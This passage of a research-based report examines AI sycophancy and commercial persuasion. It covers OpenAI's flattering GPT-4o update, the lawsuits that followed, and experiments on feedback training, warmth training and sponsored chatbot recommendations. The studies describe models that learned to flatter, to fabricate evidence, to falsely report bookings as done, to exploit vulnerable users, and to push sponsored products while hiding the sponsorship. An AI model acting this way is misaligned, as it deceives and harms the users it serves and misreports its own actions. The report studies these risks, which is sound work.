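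OpenAI's records could show whether commercial pressure played a role. According to the Times, a handful of candidates reached the A/B tests. If one of them matched HH on quality and safety and flattered users less, but brought fewer people back, OpenAI's choice of HH over it would be good evidence that return visits influenced the decision. If HH led on every measure, the test results would reveal little about OpenAI's motives, and investigators would need the messages in which staff argued for and against the release.

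Some of these records may become public. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the subpoena covers advertising, sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged.

### Attachment to GPT-4o, and its retirement

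In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

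Many users disliked the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after strong protests, and that some people had become attached to it. In October, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The declaration and memo, which came weeks before Altman's "code red", are the clearest sign in the episode that OpenAI set an engagement target in response to a less flattering model. However, the company could have pursued that target without making the model more flattering, such as by making ChatGPT faster or more capable.

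OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be about 800,000 people if the percentage was based on the 800 million weekly users the company had in late 2025. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so the percentage understates its popularity among those who could. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The company was again adjusting its models to what its keenest users liked, although warmth need not involve flattery.

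### How users noticed and explained it

Complaints about sycophancy continued after OpenAI released GPT-5. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, between July and December 2025. They read a selection closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

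Users had found several ways to detect flattery from ChatGPT. Some proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others gave the same prompt to a rival such as Claude or Gemini, or asked a question twice with different wording and saw the answer change to suit them. To get franker replies, they told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or asked questions that did not reveal the answer they hoped for. One user reported losing all motivation for a project after realising that ChatGPT's confidence in it had been flattery.

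About 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% was negative. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma or isolation, some of whom credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them through a crisis. The percentages are rough, because the search terms included common words such as "letter", "press" and "conversation", and matching words against a list does not reliably separate praise from sarcasm.

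Some users blamed RLHF. Others blamed a deliberate decision by OpenAI to keep people engaged, or blamed themselves for rewarding agreement. These beliefs are weak evidence about the cause. One user remembered the April version as objective and thought the flattery began after May, nearly the reverse of what happened. More usefully, another user quoted what they said were GPT-4o's old system instructions, which told it to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If the quotation is accurate, part of the agreeableness came from written instructions, and OpenAI could remove that part without retraining the model. That would fit OpenAI's first repair, a change to the system prompt.

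### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. PolitiFact reports that seven other parties sued in November. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that there were about a dozen private cases by spring 2026. Most alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. That allegation concerns the original model, released about a year before the April 2025 update, and Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update came out.

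Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed on his behalf, says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and that what happened to him was not a glitch. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined Brooks's chat logs found that ChatGPT had flattered him in 91% of its messages.

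On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue, and it named Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to prolong conversations, because longer conversations supply training data, sell subscriptions and raise the company's market value. In one of its examples, ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid plan to develop his theory, and he bought one. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its claims "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but lacks direct knowledge.

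OpenAI withdrew HH within days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the flattery was deliberate. Its decision to keep GG better fits the weaker charge that OpenAI tolerated a model it knew to be too flattering because the model was good at other things.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. By then, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits and one from British Columbia.

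OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reports that OpenAI said teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Some teenagers could still be heavy users. If 1% spent five hours a day and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes.

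The suits could change OpenAI's incentives even if the states never prove intent. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks. A payment of that size would exceed a third of OpenAI's current annualised revenue and make a flattering model much less profitable.

### How far one case can go

The April update shows that this kind of failure can happen at a company with safety staff, written rules against sycophancy and several stages of testing, but not how often it happens. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrew one. But withdrawals are a poor count of failures, because the GG version stayed in use although Altman thought it was too sycophantic.

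The public also learned about HH in an unusual way, because users mocked its blatant flattery and OpenAI chose to explain what had happened. If HH had been only slightly more flattering than GG, it would probably have passed the same tests, and few users would have noticed. Other companies may have released similar updates, or caught them in testing, without saying so publicly. We also can't tell from this case whether advertising makes such failures more likely, because ChatGPT did not yet carry ads.

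## Laboratory experiments: models trained to win over an audience

Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o without the reward based on user ratings, but they can train smaller models on feedback they design and compare each model before and after training. These experiments give the most direct evidence on whether rewarding a model for approval makes it less honest. Most use other language models as the audience, so their results are harder to apply to real products.

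### Thumbs-up from simulated users

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model replied to simulated users, played by another language model.
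2. The simulated users rated the replies, and the researchers kept the best and worst as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. It can learn from single rated replies, which is the form in which companies usually receive feedback, and does not need two answers to the same question.

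The researchers tried this in four settings where they expected trouble:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** A booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings afterwards. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic.
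- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% because their background descriptions implied they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions gave other cues.

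The formula for RLHF suggests why such a small minority is enough. It applies to each conversation separately, so if the text reveals that a user rewards encouragement, other users' preference for sound advice does not weaken the incentive to encourage that user. When this type of user is rare, the algorithm has fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive is just as strong.

Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations but led the model to steer more users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

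Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores even where the behaviour remained. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified a harmful reply as good for the user.

The training also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so their results don't measure how many real users have such weaknesses. They do show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness, and that a company could easily miss this.

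### Moloch's Bargain

A company's model also has to beat its rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

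For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and chose one version. Some of these people were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou compared two training methods:

- **Rejection fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand.
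- **Text feedback.** The model does the same, but also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions.

Each task used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, the audience chose between texts by the trained and original models, and GPT-4o checked each text for harmful content. A win rate of 50% means the audience had no preference.

| Measure | Qwen, original | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
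|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | – | 50.1% | 50.5% | – | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: win rate | – | 52.4% | 53.0% | – | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: win rate | – | 55.4% | 57.5% | – | 52.8% | 52.4% |
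| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the original models. Both exceptions involved disinformation in Llama's posts. With text feedback, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the posts became more popular.

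Most of the rates are low, so small changes produce large percentage increases. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, means that about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained disinformation, up from 17. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation, from about 9 pitches to 15, could easily be. El and Zou averaged three rounds of scoring, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

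The abstract, which also appears in the 2026 programme of ICML, a major machine learning conference, makes the trade-off look neater than it was because it combines results from different models and training methods. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is Llama's advantage over an even split after rejection fine-tuning, but the second comes from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with the increases in Qwen's disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method.

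Qwen's pitches contained more misrepresentation but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation, so the results do not show that the models won because they were dishonest. The audience may have rewarded confident, specific writing, which sometimes led the models to invent details. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material.

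The labels are also broader than they sound. "Disinformation" means any number that is not in the source, so a correct figure from the model's general knowledge would count. In one real error, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. "Populist language" includes phrases such as "fight for the people", which many honest candidates use. El and Zou checked 20 texts by hand for each type of harm and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that they thought encouraged something unsafe.

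El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in win rate persisted, but harm increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language rose every time. Disinformation in speeches was unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The side effects of competition therefore depend partly on the audience, even when the task and the models stay the same.

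### Rewarding a change of mind

A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, using a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's stated probability of convicting. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had made something up.

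Researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. With a juror who started at a 10% chance of convicting, the smaller model raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Both models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

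El and Zou's gentler training may explain part of the difference. Their models made one pass through examples of the better of two drafts, whereas Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning that repeatedly rewarded whatever worked. The juror's initial reluctance also mattered. The smaller model used false information in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the reluctant one.

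Some of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. The researchers showed each model claims that it or earlier versions had invented and asked whether each claim was true. Models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, and did even worse when they answered in the role of prosecutor. But teaching them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics.

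Deducting points for each such tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half. But with the penalty, training the smaller model increased the shift in the juror's belief by only about 27%, compared with 75% without the penalty and under a slightly different prompt. Baidu faced a similar trade-off when it added quality rewards to its ad writer. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved the results, although false claims remained harder to remove than coercion. The larger Qwen model that played the juror also determined which tactics were penalised and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from the prosecutor learning which tactics that model did not detect.

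### Real audiences

In an experiment with a simulated audience, if two copies of a model differ only in what the researchers rewarded and one becomes more deceptive, the reward probably caused the difference. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in products, because that depends on how many real users reward deception, how heavily the company trains on their reactions, and what other rewards and checks it uses.

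El and Zou tested one of their models on people by showing 38 participants pairs of sales texts for 49 products, one text from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. If each choice were independent, chance alone would produce a result this far from 50% in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The true uncertainty is greater because the same people and texts appear many times.

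The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, much as training on clicks made AdLlama's ads more effective. But the participants did not buy anything, so they never found out whether a product matched its description. Real customers who discover that a watch case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that if people supplied the training feedback, their outside knowledge might discourage fabrication.

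In other studies, people supplied that feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's answers against the correct answers, before and after RLHF. Williams and colleagues cite it as evidence that ordinary training can teach models to mislead evaluators about facts and code. Those evaluators were checking answers, so they had more reason to look for mistakes than someone chatting for comfort.

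In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from an earlier study of 1,500 people. Two years later, they invited 530 of those people back to talk to the models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the trained models to the original. The trained models were also more sycophantic and wordier, and tried harder to form a relationship with the user. Tailoring a model to each person's ratings added little beyond training on everyone's ratings together.

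The researchers then ran the same experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they were much worse at predicting individual choices. They also chose different topics and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen, and their longer conversations developed differently. Simulations may therefore be adequate for comparing two models overall, but they are least reliable at predicting how particular people react, and a finding like Williams and colleagues' 2% result depends on those reactions.

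### Does human feedback favour agreement?

Sycophancy could come from the people who compare answers, if they prefer to be agreed with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked three public collections of such comparisons for this preference. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user, and the researchers counted how often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more.

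| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak in the first two collections and close to zero in the third. It was often strongest where the user was right, when agreement isn't sycophancy. The collections differed most on moral and personal claims that the researchers judged wrong. Chatbot Arena's users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The choice of annotators and their instructions may therefore matter as much as any general taste for flattery.

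Training could turn even a weak preference for agreement into a strong one. Leaving ties aside, HH-RLHF's workers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 in reward. If a reward model gave every agreeable answer that bonus, RLHF with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of 2.7. A real reward model would also learn when agreement is appropriate, so these factors illustrate the risk rather than predict an outcome. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect nearly disappears when the original model is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion.

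Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on scores from an automated judge, not on these comparisons. Companies increasingly use such judges in place of people. From 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, the researchers picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Another model wrote two sets of grading rules for each value, one promoting it and one promoting its opposite. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but one set of rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views".

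After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average when the rules promoted a value, 36.9% when they promoted its opposite, and 37.9% when they were neutral. Promoting the value led to more inappropriate agreement than promoting its opposite for all 20 values, but the difference was small even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. For 20 values picked at random, the direction varied. Asking for a socially desirable trait does not reliably make a model sycophantic, and the effect depends heavily on how the rules define the trait.

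### When the model has a profile of the user

Personal information can make a model more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message designed to get them to agree with a claim they should have questioned. In some tests, the researchers first added a one-paragraph profile of the message's fictional sender.

The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message, not just to extra text. The increase shrank to 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message.

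These tests used invented people and messages written to provoke agreement, so the rates do not apply to ordinary conversations. The tests are still relevant to assistants with memory, which work similarly. A company could leave out its stored notes when a user asks the assistant to check a fact or give a frank opinion.

### Training models to be warm

Companies can also make an assistant more appealing by making it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this affects what it tells people. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact, validate the user's feelings and write as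 if to a trusted friend.

The researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training increased the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 8.6 points, in medicine.

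The effect depended on what else the user said:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A user could express a false belief simply by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. The researchers report increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract, a range that overstates the average effect on plain questions.

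To check that the harm came from warmth and not from retraining itself, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. Warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference in accuracy. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on those tests could release a warmer model without noticing that it was less accurate in conversation.

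Training these models to imitate friendly answers also introduced errors, even though nobody rewarded them for agreeing with users or retaining them. One possible reason is that people often soften or withhold unwelcome facts when they want to be kind, so the two occur together in the text models first learn from. The rewriting instructions may also have contributed, because validating a person's feelings can lead to validating a mistaken belief. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so they may have missed rewrites that dropped useful corrections.

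Instructing the original models to be warm had similar effects, but they were weaker and less consistent. The problem is therefore relevant to any company that writes a friendly persona into an assistant's instructions, although commercial training is more elaborate and may avoid some of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, but they did not test either approach.

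## Experiments with people: sponsored recommendations in chat

How much a company can gain from a persuasive assistant depends on how far people follow its advice. Experiments with shoppers suggest that steering changes people's choices enough that a company would give up a lot of money by keeping sponsors out of the assistant's answers.

### The e-book experiment

In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. The catalogue had 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers made one book in five "sponsored", picking them at random, so a person who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

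- **Search.** A page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot looked up five books per request and showed the sponsored one first, but described them all neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The researchers also told the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion.** Participants got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a label.
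- **Hidden persuasion.** The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, chosen at random: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
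| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

(The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.)

Chat with ad placement differed from search by only 4.4 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Persuasion by the assistant added 34 points to the effect of placement, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another.

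Suppose a shop earned 50 cents for each sponsored book and every choice led to a sale. A thousand customers would bring in $134 with placement alone and $306 with persuasion. The shop could earn the extra $172 by adding a few lines to an existing model's instructions, without training a new one.

Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots promoted sponsored books. When the chatbots persuaded openly, their descriptions of these books were 67 words longer on average and far more likely to contain superlatives or appeals to the reader's own tastes. The chatbots also made other books sound less appealing by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their tactics in response to each customer. This kind of bias would still be difficult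 to regulate, because a lukewarm description of a book need not contain anything false.

### Ads below an answer

The chat with placement most closely resembles the ads that OpenAI shows below ChatGPT's answers. It was in one way a harsher test, because the sponsored book appeared unlabeled among the chatbot's own recommendations. The small effect is good evidence for keeping ads from influencing how answers are written. It may understate the effect of real ads, because OpenAI matches them to the conversation, although people may choose a well-matched product because it suits them.

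Sponsored Agents let a business's own AI agent talk to people who click its ad. These people have at least chosen to talk to a seller, so this is closer to labelled persuasion than the e-book experiment, in which the adviser was also the persuader.

Even a separate ad can affect an answer if the model reads it. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Хусаинов (2026), in *Реклама лекарства перед вопросом сдвигала выбор препарата у 12 чат-ботов*, a Russian account of the study, reports that the ad came before the patient description and that the models mentioned it in only about a third of cases. A company that wants independent answers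 therefore has to keep ads out of the text its model reads, including during follow-up questions.

### Noticing, and second thoughts

Qiu and Mei argue that people cannot discount commercial influence that they do not perceive. In the e-book experiment, only 22% of participants who faced open persuasion and 15% of those who faced hidden persuasion reported any bias. People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. Hiding the persuasion reduced its effect by about 20 points, so a seller has to give up some influence to keep it hidden.

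After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the differences between versions were no larger than chance would explain. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. But roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so many may not have cared much which book it was. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the e-books and paid out the retail price, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

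The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. If about 35% had kept their book at first, a five-point drop means about one in seven of them gave it up. The share who kept their book also fell by 3.2 points after chat with placement, where the promotion had barely affected choices. Some people apparently object to secret promotion by a chatbot whether or not it influenced their choice.

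A company might not see this resentment in its own figures. Participants rated every chat version, including those with persuasion, as more satisfying than search, although they were no more confident that the book suited them. A shop that judged its assistant by satisfaction and sales would conclude that persuasion was a success.

### Labels and warnings

Labels and a warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points. The margins of error allow anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, and the two groups were recruited a few weeks apart, so the experiment cannot rule out that labels help somewhat. But they clearly did not protect most people. One explanation is that people can see from a label which product is sponsored, but not that the chatbot's description of it, or of its rivals, is a sales pitch. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship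 as a sign of quality.

An earlier experiment found that people easily miss such labels. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024; published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*). The chatbot sorted each request by topic, inferred a profile of the user from the chat, and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. A user planning a trip to Seoul would get an ad related to travel.

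The researchers divided 179 people between a chatbot without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one with labelled ads. Of those shown labelled ads, 49.15% noticed no ads. That figure fits 29 people out of 59, so the true rate could be more than ten points higher or lower. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than those without ads, but found the chatbot with labelled ads less trustworthy and more intrusive. Very few clicked on the label to learn more, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. Tang and Shin (2026) add in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

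These results give a company a reason not to label ads, since in this experiment users trusted it less when it labelled them but not when it concealed them. Qin, Lin and Zhang (2026) found something similar in *When AI Advertises*. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that, in their experiment, an advertising label on a product that users had explicitly asked for reduced their trust in the AI because it made the AI seem less neutral. This loss of trust is reasonable if the sponsorship affected the recommendation, but not if the assistant would have recommended the product anyway. A label alone does not let users tell which is the case.

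The position of an ad matters too. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad into the same answer at four positions for each of 258 conversations: before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it. People compared the versions in pairs on six questions, with and without labels, producing 18,576 judgements.

Ads before the answer were unpopular whether or not they were labelled. People liked unlabelled ads best late in the answer and labelled ads best after it. Judging from the scores, readers would prefer a labelled ad after the answer to one late in the answer about 59% of the time, excluding ties.

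The annotators also said which ad they would click if they had to click one. Without labels, the position they liked best did poorly for clicks, so the interests of readers and advertisers conflicted. With labels, the position after the answer was both the best liked and the most often chosen for a click. This supports the layout OpenAI chose for ChatGPT, although the study did not include answers without ads, and hypothetical clicks are weaker evidence than real ones.

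A warning may work better if it exposes the persuasion as well as the sponsor. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out an AI agent's manipulative tactics to the person receiving its advice. The interface lowered people's average rating of the agent's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51, a large effect of 0.84 standard deviations. People who had used it still rated the advice lower after everyone had learned the agent's true incentive. Trust in AI in general fell whether or not people had used the interface, which is a drawback for honest assistants. Lower trust does not guarantee better decisions, and a company that profits from persuasion would have little reason to install such a tool.

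### When the sponsor and the user want different things

The chatbots in the e-book experiment were told to persuade, but a softer instruction can be enough to make a model act against a customer's interests. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company. The instructions suggested favouring airlines that paid a commission, but did not require it. The models had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

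Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the researchers stated exact figures, models responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%. This looks more like following a hint than trying to maximise the company's income. But when a user could afford only the cheap ticket, models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time.

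Other tests showed how models handled different conflicts:

- **Unrequested offers.** Users asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials.
- **Disclosure.** When models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned it, although it was among the models least inclined to recommend the expensive flight.
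- **Unneeded services.** Every model solved a mathematics problem when asked, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised a sponsored study service in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did.
- **Harmful products.** Users in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The instructions told models to promote a payday lender only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lender at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials.

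The payday loan result shows that a model can refuse a sponsor whose product would hurt the user. But no model was reliable across all the tests, so a company would have to check each kind of conflict separately. Instructions to protect the customer worked on many models, but GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

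*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that users could add to their messages to reduce sponsored recommendations. The most effective one, about 30 tokens long, cut the rate of such recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table presumably works because it puts the prices side by side. However, users would have to suspect a bias before they thought to ask for one, and most participants in the e-book experiment did not suspect any.

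Wu and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. They also wrote the sponsors' instructions themselves, so their results show what could happen if a company put such instructions into its assistant. OpenAI says it does not do this with ChatGPT's answers.

### Instructed and trained persuasion

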